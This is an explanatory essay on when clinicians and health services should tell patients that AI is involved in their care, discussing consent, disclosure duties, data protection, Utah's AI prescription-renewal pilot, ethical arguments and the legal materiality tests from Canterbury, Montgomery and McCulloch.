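# When Disclosure of AI Involvement Should Stop Being Required

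## Disclosure, consent and the kinds of AI involvement

Disclosure of AI involvement means telling a person that an AI system took part, or will take part, in a service they receive. The issue comes up in banking, teaching and customer service, but most of the debate concerns medical care, because clinicians already have legal duties to tell patients what they propose to do and to get their agreement. Medicine uses AI in many ways, from laboratory machines to systems that talk with patients, and patients hear about only some of them.

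Consider a woman in Utah who takes tablets for high blood pressure. A nurse draws her blood, an analyser measures the potassium, and laboratory software checks the result and releases it to her doctor. Nobody tells her about the analyser or the software. Some weeks later, her prescription runs out and she goes online to renew it through a pilot programme run by a company called Doctronic, which uses an AI system to renew prescriptions. Before the system discusses her request, Doctronic must tell her that she is interacting with generative AI (AI that produces text or other content), and she must acknowledge the notice. The state and the company set these terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which they signed in October 2025.

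Patients are told about automated prescription renewals but not about the automated release of blood results, even though the renewals get more human review. At the Turkish university hospital laboratory that Çinpolat (2026) studied in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay tests*, software released 71% of test results without human intervention and sent the rest, which had broken some rule, to a specialist. In Utah, doctors were still reviewing every renewal order in July 2026, as the Associated Press journalist Matthew Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

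The two systems also differ in other ways. The laboratory software applies fixed limits to a number, and her doctor then interprets the result. Doctronic's system holds a conversation and makes a medical decision that state and federal laws otherwise reserve for licensed professionals. It is also new, whereas automated blood tests are so familiar that hardly anyone thinks of them as automated. How long the two should be treated differently depends on which of these differences justifies the notice. If the renewal is worth mentioning because the system is new, the notice will become unnecessary as people get used to such systems. If it is worth mentioning because no clinician makes the decision, the notice will still be needed after people get used to them, and it will matter more once the doctors stop reviewing.

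### The elements of informed consent

A person gives informed consent when she is able to decide, knows what she is agreeing to, acts without pressure, and then agrees. *Consent to treatment*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), explains each part. Capacity means that she understands the information and can use it to reach a decision. Voluntariness means that she makes the decision herself, without pressure from medical staff, friends or family. She must be told what the treatment involves, its benefits and risks, any reasonable alternatives, and what will happen without it. She can agree aloud, in writing, or by a gesture such as holding out an arm for a blood test, so long as she understands what is about to happen. So the woman with high blood pressure did consent to her blood test, though she may never have seen a form.

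The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress divide informed consent more finely, into seven elements. Their list, which appears in an encyclopedia article titled *Informed Consent*, starts with two preconditions, competence and voluntariness. The next three elements concern information (disclosure, a recommendation and understanding), and the last two make up consent itself (a decision and an authorization). This division is helpful for AI because it shows that disclosure is only one part of informed consent. A clinic can tell a patient about a system without her understanding it, or without asking whether she agrees to it.

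Consent also has an object. One person agrees to another person's action "under a certain description", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The woman agreed to a blood test. She did not agree, in so many words, to a blood test whose result software would release, and whether her agreement reached that far depends on how much detail the description has to contain. One answer is general consent: agreement to care as a whole, which people take to cover the ordinary tools used in giving it. The alternative is specific consent, meaning agreement to the use of AI itself, separate from agreement to the test or treatment. (Philosophers sometimes use "general consent" for something far broader, a blank permission for whatever the doctor thinks best, and bioethicists usually frown on that. Ordinary tools are a more modest matter, since the patient still knows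 which test she is having.)

A clinic's description of a patient's care cannot include every detail, down to the make of the needle and the version number of the software, so some rule has to settle where the description stops. In law, that rule is materiality. Information is material if it is important enough to a decision that the clinician must disclose it.

### Four duties

People who demand that clinics tell patients about AI may mean any of four duties. These duties differ in what the clinic must do and how the patient can respond, and they need not begin or end at the same time.

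The most demanding duty is to ask for specific consent. The clinic explains that it would like to use AI and waits for an answer. Patients only have a real choice if there is an alternative when they refuse. Under Doctronic's proposal to the state of Utah, for example, patients consent to take part and can at any point ask for a human physician to review the request.

Notification is disclosure without a request for agreement. NHS England, which leads the English health service, takes this approach to ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, NHS England does not require explicit consent for these programs in direct care, but staff must inform patients at the start of each interaction. On a screen, notification is easy to confuse with consent because both may end with a click. Doctronic's users must acknowledge receipt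 of the AI notice, which shows that they saw it but not that they agreed to take part.

A clinic may also publish general information about its use of AI, on a website or a waiting-room poster, without addressing any one patient. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making and Informed Consent*, suggest something similar for minor uses. A hospital may not need to tell each patient that software tidied the grammar of a text a clinician had approved, though it should be open about the practice. Public bodies can also publish information, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, which describes the progress of the renewal pilot and includes summaries of the company's reports. Such information serves people who look for it, including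 journalists and researchers, but does not inform patients who never look.

That leaves the duty to answer truthfully when a patient asks. Utah's AI statute, in its first form, imposed only this duty on ordinary businesses but required doctors and other regulated professionals to disclose their use of generative AI prominently and in advance. It did not require anyone to obtain consent, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*. Even when a doctor may withhold information, for instance from a patient who would rather not hear a grim prognosis, outright lies "surely remain forbidden", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To meet the duty, a clinic has to keep track of its systems, because a receptionist who has no record of which software read a patient's heart tracing cannot answer truthfully.

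Asking patients for consent to AI involvement requires telling them about it, but a clinic can tell them without asking for consent, so its duties can end one at a time. A hospital might stop asking patients to consent to AI-supported scan reading but keep mentioning it in appointment letters for some years, then move the information to its website. It would still owe a straight answer to any patient who asked. An argument that consent forms for AI have become pointless therefore doesn't establish that hospitals may stop disclosing its use.

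### Consent to treatment and consent to data use

Medical AI uses personal data, so it is also subject to data protection law, which has its own terms for consent. Koliou and colleagues point out that people use the phrase "consent for medical AI" for three issues: whether the patient validly consents to the treatment, whether the AI's role is material to that decision, and whether the patient's data is processed lawfully. The issues overlap, but a hospital can comply with data protection law and still fail to tell a patient something she needed to know about her treatment.

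Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a lawful basis under Article 6 to process personal data, and must meet a further condition under Article 9 for sensitive data such as health data. Consent is one of several possible bases. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and NHS England advises that when AI processes data to inform a professional's decision about a patient's care, the condition for direct care in Article 9(2)(h) will generally apply. The hospital then does not need the patient's consent under data protection law to run the software. The common-law duty of confidentiality does involve consent, although staff may take it as implied. In its guidance on care records, NHS England warns against confusing consent under confidentiality with rights under data protection law, and does not cover consent to treatment.

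The NHS advises organisations that using a technology in direct care does not require consent from the people whose data it uses. This advice concerns data and leaves open whether a woman having a mammogram should be told that software will help to read it. She may also accept the software but object to its manufacturer keeping her images to train the next version.

The two sets of rules can also change at different times. If hospitals stopped mentioning an AI system because it had become ordinary, the GDPR's requirements of a lawful basis, transparency and security would still apply to it. So would Article 22, which gives people specific protection when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

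### From component to agent

AI can be used in care in at least four ways, which differ in how directly the system interacts with the patient and influences the decision. The most remote use is as a component inside a device, where it turns a sample or signal into a measurement and the patient never interacts with it.

Decision support gives information or advice to a person who makes the decision. Much of it predates the current wave of AI. Automatic electrocardiogram readers and rule-based risk classifiers affect treatment, but clinicians do not usually discuss them with patients, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), which presents a framework by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues.

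Other systems produce text or speech that reaches the patient, such as a letter, a chatbot's answer or a voice on the telephone. A clinician may or may not have read the words first, and the patient may assume they came from a person. Where the patient interacts with the system directly, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a November 2026 review.

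An autonomous AI agent chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) applies the term to Doctronic's system. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the system interviews the patient, checks her prescription history and possible drug interactions, and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Flagged cases go to a physician instead. While doctors review every order, the agent is autonomous more by design than in practice. Mello and colleagues left autonomous systems out of their framework in July 2025 because health care rarely used them, but Utah signed its agreement three months later.

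A product can change category as it gains functions. Koliou and colleagues imagine a tool for patients facing colorectal surgery that begins as a plain-language leaflet. It then gains a chatbot that answers questions from the leaflet, later an estimate of the patient's own risk of complications, and finally a ranking of her treatment options. The tool could keep the same name throughout, but it would have moved through four of the five levels in their scheme, which range from backstage editing to influence over treatment. The scheme grades a tool by the most influential thing it actually does. It is a proposal that nobody has formally validated, and it does not cover agents that act by themselves, since even its top level leaves the decision with the surgeon and the patient. Grading by function is still useful for disclosure, because a hospital that has decided what to tell patients about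 the leaflet has to decide again when the tool starts ranking treatments.

Five cases span the range from component to agent:

- A blood analyser measures substances in a sample, and software releases the results that pass a set of rules.
- A computer-read electrocardiogram is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity with an interpretation that a program suggests to the clinician.
- In AI-supported mammography, software helps radiologists to find signs of cancer in X-ray images of the breast.
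- An AI-drafted message from a clinic is a reply to a patient that a language model wrote and that a member of staff may have edited.
- A prescription-renewal agent decides whether a patient can continue with an existing medicine and sends the order to a pharmacy.

The blood analyser differs from the other examples on this list. The software in Çinpolat's laboratory applies limits that people chose in advance and tested for about six months, which many would call automation rather than AI. It is still a useful comparison because the laboratory handles around 270,000 tests a month, most of the results go out without anyone approving them one by one, and few patients would expect to be told.

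## Moral reasons for telling people, and what would end each

People who think clinics should tell patients about AI give several moral reasons, each of which depends on some fact about the system, the patient or the health service. If that fact changes, the reason no longer applies, though others may. For example, showing that a hospital's mammography software is safe addresses a patient's worry about missed cancers, but other patients may still object to AI on principle or assume that only radiologists looked at their images.

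In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argued that clinicians must tell patients when they use machine learning (AI that learns patterns from data) to recommend treatment. He changed his mind a year later in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), where he rejects four arguments for such a duty, based on risk, rights, autonomy and materiality. The materiality argument is best discussed with the law. Hatherley considers only whether it is wrong for a clinician to say nothing, not whether it would be wise to speak.

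Hatherley's argument covers only decision support from "locked" systems, which no longer learn from new data once they are in use. Computer-read electrocardiograms and AI-supported mammography can fit that description, but a system that renews prescriptions by itself does not. He also does not excuse clinicians from answering patients' questions. In the thesis, he called a duty to answer patients who ask "relatively uncontroversial", and argued about whether clinicians must volunteer the information.

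### Risk

The argument from risk holds that patients are entitled to decide whether to accept substantial risks to their health, and that medical AI exposes them to such risks, so clinicians must tell patients when they use it. Some of its defenders have worked out what clinicians should say. In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, Frank Ursin and colleagues (2021) set out to write a checklist for family doctors who use AI to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage.

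One risk is that an attacker could alter a scan too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the software misread it. Software may also perform worse in a new hospital than it did in testing, or learn a pattern that is true but dangerous to act on. In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The asthmatics did better because hospitals treated them more intensively, so a doctor who relied on the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. Bias is another risk. For example, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, children, people with a high body mass index and people with darker skin may get worse ultrasound results because developers had too few images of them.

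Hatherley thinks the danger from attacks is exaggerated. Attackers have more to gain from insurance fraud than from harming patients, and simple detectors score above 98% on a standard measure of how well they tell altered images from genuine ones. He adds that nobody asks clinicians to warn patients about ransomware, although it has already harmed patients by shutting down operating theatres.

He argues that hospitals should deal with the other risks before patients encounter the system. If software might work badly in new places or for some groups, the hospital should test it on its own patients first, restrict its role or do without it. Disclosure would not fix the fault, and it would shift responsibility onto the patient, because the hospital could say it had told her if something went wrong.

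Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. Consent makes some acts permissible that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting into a person's body, but it cannot make it permissible to use a diagnostic tool that the doctor has good reason to think is faulty. Patients cannot assess or fix the fault, and a health system has a duty to give all of them safe and fair care, whatever any of them signs. They compare a chatbot that screens people for depression, which a patient may be free to decline, with software that searches medical records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Usually neither patients nor clinicians can opt out of the sepsis alerts. The hospital needs sufficient evidence for both tools before it uses either, and it makes sense to ask which of them requires consent only after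 the hospital has that evidence.

These arguments are convincing for faults that somebody could have removed. But software that passes every test will still make some mistakes, just as a well-performed operation still carries a risk of infection. Surgeons disclose that risk, and nobody concludes that they should stop operating. *Ten years on*, an article about what British doctors must warn patients about, treats error in machine-learning advice as the same kind of inherent risk, because the clinician's care and skill cannot remove it. Its example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that used data from a single New York hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed bias in the drug treatments it recommended for their patients. English courts have yet to decide whether doctors must disclose such a risk.

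Hatherley also objects that clinicians do not warn patients about their own prejudices. Defenders of disclosure answer that bias in software is more dangerous, because the software's workings are hidden and people stop checking machines they have come to rely on. Hatherley points to research in which people, especially experts, rejected an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement. Both tendencies are plausible, so someone has to measure how much harm a particular tool does in a particular clinic.

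The argument from risk therefore depends on the difference the tool makes. Suppose trials show that radiologists who use a program miss fewer cancers than radiologists who don't, and raise no more false alarms. Clinicians then have no risk-based reason to single out the program, and if anything have a reason to tell women when a clinic lacks it. The evidence has to cover patients like the one being screened, so this reason for disclosure could end for most women in a screening programme but persist for a group that the trials barely included. It could also return after a software update, or if the program is moved to a hospital with different scanners. A system that keeps learning while in use, which Hatherley's argument does not cover, may also come to differ from the version that researchers tested.

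Disclosure might also help hospitals find faults. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that a patient who knows AI contributed to her scan is better placed to report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If patients do report such errors, that would be a reason to tell them in the early years of a system's use.

### The right to refuse

Some patients object to AI no matter how well it works. If they have a right to refuse it, clinicians must tell them when it is used, because patients can't refuse AI they don't know about. Hatherley examines this argument for a right of refusal that the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed. The weak version of the right lets patients refuse diagnosis or treatment planning that AI performs by itself, while the strong version lets them refuse any in which AI plays a part. Only the strong version could require disclosure of decision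 support, where a clinician is always involved.

According to Hatherley, the strong version rests on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient's concern is rational in this sense if she can explain consistently how society might end up in an undesirable state, and her explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. She might fear that AI will outmatch doctors, or that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Proof that the software reads scans accurately would not reassure her, and might make her fear about doctors worse.

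Hatherley objects that a right like this would cover far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, the American arrangement in which insurers hold down costs by limiting patients' choice of doctors and treatments, yet patients have no right to refuse it. The right would also be expensive, because as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray and MRI machines, hospitals would have to spend money that other patients need on a second service without it. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could in such cases demand less AI instead of none, but Hatherley thinks this badly weakens their rationale. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a bioinformatician in its focus groups similarly asked whether a surgeon must get permission for a type of suture, and then use a different one that she thinks is wrong because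 the patient prefers it.

A narrower right avoids most of this. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns large language models (the systems behind chatbots), ties the strength of a refusal to the interest the patient wants to protect. She may not want the clinic to send her records to an outside company, or she may belong to a population in which nobody has validated the model. These reasons concern her own data and care, so a hospital can accept them without committing itself to honouring every objection to modern medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that clinicians should respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and that refusing should not lead to unjustified delay or inferior care.

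Patients may also have a use for the information even when they cannot refuse AI. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) lists a right to know that AI was involved and how as the minimum, with second opinions and human-only care as further rights. Even if a hospital owns no scanner without machine learning, it can tell a woman that software helped to read her images, and she can take them to a radiologist elsewhere. Telling her costs much less than running a parallel service without AI.

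A patient may object to AI precisely because it is everywhere, so familiarity would not end this argument. The argument would lose its force if she had no alternative left to choose, but it would be strange if a hospital could escape a duty by closing its own alternative. A fairer condition is that care without AI has become either clearly worse or too expensive to maintain for the few who want it, and that a second opinion would involve the same software. The weak version of the right would instead apply more over time. It hardly applies to mammography while radiologists make the decisions, but it would apply in full to Doctronic's renewals once doctors stopped reviewing them.

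### Autonomy and shared decisions

In shared decision-making, the clinician provides the evidence, the patient works out what she prefers in light of it, and they decide together. This is a middle course between the clinician deciding for the patient's own good and the clinician giving her the facts and leaving her to decide alone. AI can interfere with this process by bringing somebody else's values into the decision or by producing advice that the clinician cannot explain. On this argument, clinicians should disclose their use of AI because they should protect patients' autonomy.

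Hatherley reports that Watson for Oncology ranked treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life above treatments likely to preserve its quality. Some patients would choose the other way round. A numerical threshold can also reflect values. Suppose mammography software estimates the probability *p* that a woman has cancer, and the clinic calls her back for tests if *p* is above some threshold. Let *M* be the harm of missing a cancer and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Calling her back does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The threshold should therefore be 1/50, or 2%, if missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and 5% if it is 19 times as bad. A woman with a 3% probability would be called back under the first threshold but not the second, even though the software's reading of her images was the same.

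Hatherley replies that medicine is already full of such values. A textbook may recommend one trade-off over another, and clinicians differ in how much evidence they want before making a diagnosis, but nobody expects them to tell patients which textbook they read. Hatherley considers the threat to autonomy negligible as long as the clinician knows what values the system contains and discusses the options responsibly.

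That condition matters because a radiologist who has never learned what trade-off the manufacturer chose cannot raise it with a patient. Gerdes (2025) warns of a "double paternalism", in which the physician follows accurate advice that she does not understand and the patient then follows the physician. The problem may grow. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* says that clinicians may become less able to explain individual outputs as systems become more sophisticated.

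Hatherley thinks disclosure would not help, at least where the clinician cannot explain the AI's advice. If a patient asks why she has one diagnosis and not another, and the doctor can only answer that the AI said so, having mentioned the AI beforehand brings the doctor no closer to an explanation. Hatherley is right about that, although the patient would at least learn where the doctor's confidence came from and could ask how often the system is wrong. A bare notice also tells patients little about the values involved. A woman who hears that software helped to read her mammogram learns nothing about the threshold. She needs to hear about the trade-off behind it, and would need to just as much if a national guideline had set the threshold.

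The autonomy argument for telling patients about AI would no longer apply once clinicians knew the values built into a system, could explain its advice well enough to discuss it, and could depart from it when a patient had different priorities. It is weak where patients' values hardly affect the result, as with a potassium measurement. Greater accuracy would not be enough to end the argument, because even if software accurately estimates a woman's probability of cancer at 3%, somebody still has to decide whether that is high enough to call her back.

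### Honesty

Hatherley quotes Ursin and colleagues, who say that failure to disclose "may amount to a form of deceit", but none of his own four arguments is about honesty as such. The argument from honesty is that clinicians should not leave patients with false beliefs about their care that a few words would correct. A patient who hears nothing about AI may believe that a person did all the work, so her clinician should tell her that AI was involved.

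Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, discusses this under the heading of veracity, the virtue of truthfulness. Some patients care about AI for reasons that an assessment of medical risk would not cover, such as a fear that it will put people out of work. The duty to answer questions truthfully would protect such a patient if she asked, but she may not ask because it may not occur to her that AI could be involved. Her doctor may not know that she cares, and may not fully understand which of the clinic's devices use AI.

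One can object that silence is not lying, and that no appointment is long enough to cover everything a patient might have opinions about. Pruski adds that some patients know their aversion to AI is partly irrational and would rather benefit from AI without worrying about it. But they cannot say so until someone has raised the subject.

Silence does mislead, however, when the circumstances invite a false conclusion. The woman in Utah probably had no belief about who or what measured her potassium, but if she got a message with her doctor's name at the bottom, she would naturally suppose that the doctor had written it. So the strength of the argument depends on what patients expect, which varies. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he did not ask a plumber about his tools and saw no reason to ask a doctor. Another wanted to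 know, so that he could tell when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, overwhelmingly expected doctors to tell patients whenever they used it. Such studies are a poor guide to what patients assume when nobody has mentioned AI, because the researchers had to mention it to ask.

Pruski advises telling patients in advance, for now, when AI contributes substantially to diagnosis or treatment, because they cannot yet be expected to ask about it. Pruski expects this to change as AI becomes ubiquitous. Honesty is the moral reason for disclosure that routine use of AI could weaken most directly, but only by changing what patients believe. If every hospital used software to read scans while most patients still thought a radiologist worked alone, saying nothing would mislead more people than it does today. It would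 mislead hardly anyone if patients took the software for granted.

Even then, common knowledge would not excuse a false statement. Suppose a clinic sends a patient a message that begins "I have looked at your results" and ends with her doctor's name, when no doctor has looked at them. The clinic has deceived her, even if she knows that clinics use AI to write their messages.

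## The legal test of what a patient must be told

A clinician who doesn't mention AI has legally failed to inform the patient only if the AI's involvement was material, meaning important enough to the patient's decision. Judges have long disagreed about whose view of importance should count. Some ask what doctors usually tell their patients. Others ask what a reasonable patient would want to know, and British and Australian judges also consider what the doctor should have realised the particular patient would want to know. These tests can give different answers as AI becomes ordinary, because doctors may come to regard a program as too familiar to mention years before their patients have heard of it.

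Courts have hardly begun to apply these tests to AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says the case law is limited and current doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose the use of AI in most cases. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about spinal surgery, childbirth and absent surgeons.

### What doctors usually say

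Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would customarily disclose. The Supreme Court of Kansas adopted this rule in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen writes in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that American states are split roughly evenly between this standard and one based on the patient.

A doctor's duty to disclose AI depends on whether doctors customarily tell patients about it, not on whether they customarily use it or on what patients know or want. Suppose every hospital in a state uses software to help read mammograms and no radiologist mentions it. A woman who sued over not being told would probably lose, even if most patients had no idea the software existed. If radiologists had mentioned it from the start, they would have created a duty to do so, which would last until enough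 of them stopped, even if patients already knew about the software.

Judges have no custom to consult when a technology is new. Cohen suggests looking at how doctors treat similar tools, and his impression is that few doctors mention the simpler computer aids they use in the background. That would count against a duty to mention AI.

American malpractice law, however, is becoming less attached to custom. The American Law Institute announced in *Torts* (2024) that its members had approved a restatement of medical malpractice law on 17 May of that year. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its restatements summarise the law and sometimes encourage small changes to it, but they are not binding unless a court adopts them. This one lets juries override customary practice in some cases if it falls short of contemporary standards, according to *A New Legal Standard for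 Medical Malpractice*. A hospital that did not tell patients about its use of AI might then find it harder to persuade a jury by showing that other hospitals don't tell them either.

That is an inference from the restatement's general approach to care. Informed consent has two sections of its own, one on the duty and its exceptions and one on causation, according to the contents list published by The ALI Adviser. Hall (2024), one of the project's reporters, writes in *Informed Consent in the Restatement* that courts have dealt with informed consent for less time, and less often, than with core malpractice law. Kohn (2024), an adviser to the project, criticises its consent provisions but still counts them among its particularly important contributions.

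### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The leading American case against the professional standard concerned a nineteen-year-old typist at the FBI who had back pain. His surgeon proposed spinal surgery without telling him that it could cause paralysis, a risk the surgeon later put at about 1%. A day after the operation, the patient fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he could not move his legs, and years later he still needed crutches. The surgeon testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

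In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence. More fundamentally, it thought that if patients have a right to decide on their treatment, doctors can't decide how much they learn. The court therefore rejected professional custom as the test and adopted the reasonable-patient standard. Under that standard, a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably attach significance to it when deciding whether to go ahead with treatment.

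Applying this to mammography software, a judge would first ask whether the duty covers this kind of information. In *Canterbury*, the duty covered the hazards of the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and what would probably happen without treatment. A program's tendency to miss certain cancers is a hazard. The mere fact that a program was used is harder to fit into these categories, unless reading by radiologists alone counts as an alternative. The judge would then consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A very small chance of death or serious disability may be significant, so there is no percentage below which a doctor can safely say nothing.

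The judge would also have to ask what patients already know. According to the D.C. Circuit, doctors need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication are aware of, such as infection after an operation. Infection can still be serious, but a warning would tell patients nothing new. By the same reasoning, radiologists could stop mentioning software once ordinary women knew that it helped to read mammograms, even if some of them still disliked the idea. It would not be enough for every hospital to have the software if patients had never heard of it. General awareness would not cover particulars either, since a woman might know that hospitals use such programs but not that the one at her clinic performs badly on breasts as dense as hers.

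Cohen points out a circularity here. Whether patients care about AI depends partly on how common it is and how much they know about its use, which in turn depends partly on whether the law makes doctors disclose it now. A duty to disclose could therefore help make AI use so widely known that the duty is no longer needed, but if hospitals kept quiet, patients would remain unaware and disclosure would still be worthwhile. Disclosure might also make patients worry. Cohen compares it with the special consent rules that legislators have imposed on abortion, often to discourage women from having one. Patients given a separate form for AI, but none for the other things that shape a doctor's advice, might reasonably infer that AI was more dangerous than the rest.

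### The particular patient

Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, told her obstetrician more than once that she was anxious about giving birth vaginally. There was a 9–10% risk the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk, because she believed women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was usually against their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered an injury that a caesarean would have prevented.

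In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, a test much like the one in *Canterbury*. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would probably attach significance to it. The court took this second test from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye had asked anxiously about the risks of an operation that could blind the other.

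The second limb protects patients whose views don't change along with everyone else's. Suppose that in ten years most women take mammography software for granted, but one has told her doctor that a similar program missed her sister's cancer. The doctor knows the risk of a missed cancer matters more to her than to most patients, so what he must tell her does not depend only on how ordinary the software has become.

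A doctor may also be expected to work out what matters to a patient who has not said. Bridges (2024) argues that obstetricians and other clinicians should disclose their reliance on AI that is likely to encode racial bias. Bridges writes about the United States, but the argument fits *Montgomery*. If a system is known to perform worse for Black women, a doctor treating a Black woman has reason to think she would want to know.

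The second limb does not cover a concern that the doctor has no reason to suspect. The UK Supreme Court recognised that doctors cannot realistically rely on patients to ask, because those who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. But its test concerns risks of injury, and a judge would have to extend it to cover a woman whose only objection is that AI will put radiologists out of work. The court did accept that patients may have non-medical reasons for their decisions, which leaves some room for such an extension.

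Both courts allowed doctors to withhold information that would itself seriously harm a patient, but not to withhold it merely because she might then decline treatment the doctor thinks she needs. A hospital might worry that patients will irrationally refuse good software. Cohen also worries that disclosure could lead patients to distrust sound recommendations, and treats this as a reason for lawmakers to be careful about requiring it. But once a risk is material, a hospital cannot use that worry to justify not disclosing it.

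### Who decides what the alternatives are

Under *Montgomery*, doctors must also tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. The UK Supreme Court considered this duty again in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch had twice gone into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist neither prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs nor discussed them with him, because in her professional judgement they were not appropriate. He died, and the claimants argued that she should have told him about the drugs and let him choose.

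The judges disagreed and held that the professional practice test decides which treatments are reasonable alternatives. The test is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains. However, Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that a doctor who considers several treatments reasonable cannot mention only the one he or she prefers.

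*McCulloch* restores a role for professional opinion in a test that *Montgomery* had based on patients. Suppose a woman would like radiologists to read her mammogram without software. A judge would first have to decide whether that is an alternative treatment or only another way of doing the same test. If it is an alternative, the clinic must mention it as long as her doctor considers it reasonable. If software-assisted reading becomes the standard of care, her doctor may conclude that unaided reading is no longer good enough, and could stop mentioning it if a responsible body of radiologists agreed. The radiologists would not have to be unanimous, so doctors could stop mentioning unaided reading while some hospitals still offered it.

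That would end only the duty to describe the alternative. A clinic would still have to mention any material risk of the software-assisted reading it recommended. But patients who want to avoid AI may find it more useful to know about the alternative than about the risks.

### Proving that disclosure would have changed the decision

To win the usual American claim over nondisclosure, as Cohen sets it out, a patient must prove that her doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that the risk then materialised, and that disclosure would have led to a different decision. The claim fails if an exception applies, such as an emergency. So a woman whose mammogram the software read correctly has no claim of this kind, even if she would have objected strongly to its use.

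Courts differ over whose decision to consider when they ask what would have happened if the patient had been told of the risk. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because a patient who has already been harmed can only guess what she would have done, and bitterness may colour the guess. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court asked what Mrs Montgomery herself would probably have done. It relied mainly on her obstetrician's statement that Mrs Montgomery would no doubt have requested a caesarean if she had heard about the risk.

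This requirement differs from materiality. A reasonable woman could attach significance to the use of software and still go ahead. The information would have been material, but withholding it would not have changed her decision. If the software then missed her cancer, she would also have to show that declining it would have spared her the harm, for instance because radiologists working alone would have seen the tumour. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *McCulloch*, the lower courts held that the claim would have failed on causation even if the doctor had been negligent.

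Causation will therefore probably become harder to prove as AI becomes ordinary. Fewer patients will want to refuse it, and those who do may not find a clinic that works without it. A clinic could still have a legal duty to disclose but face almost no risk of paying damages for breaching it, so a lack of successful lawsuits would be poor evidence that patients do not care.

### Is AI a source or a decision-maker?

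Cohen concludes that American doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped them form a recommendation. A doctor's advice already draws on half-remembered lectures, the habits of former colleagues, journal articles and recent patients, and nobody expects her to list these sources. If AI is one more source, she need not mention it under either the professional or the reasonable-patient standard. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so the question may not arise there when a program suggests a drug.

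Cohen imagines a doctor who chooses treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Patients would surely want to know. Doctors cannot explain how an opaque AI system reaches its answers, but they also prescribed aspirin without being able to explain how it worked. Unlike the toy, aspirin is backed by good reason to believe that it works, which for most drugs comes from a regulator's approval. This suggests that doctors should disclose their reliance on AI when nobody has properly checked the system. On that view, the duty would end once there was good evidence that the system worked, even if few hospitals had adopted it. Cohen wonders, though, why lawmakers who want AI checked would not simply require the checks.

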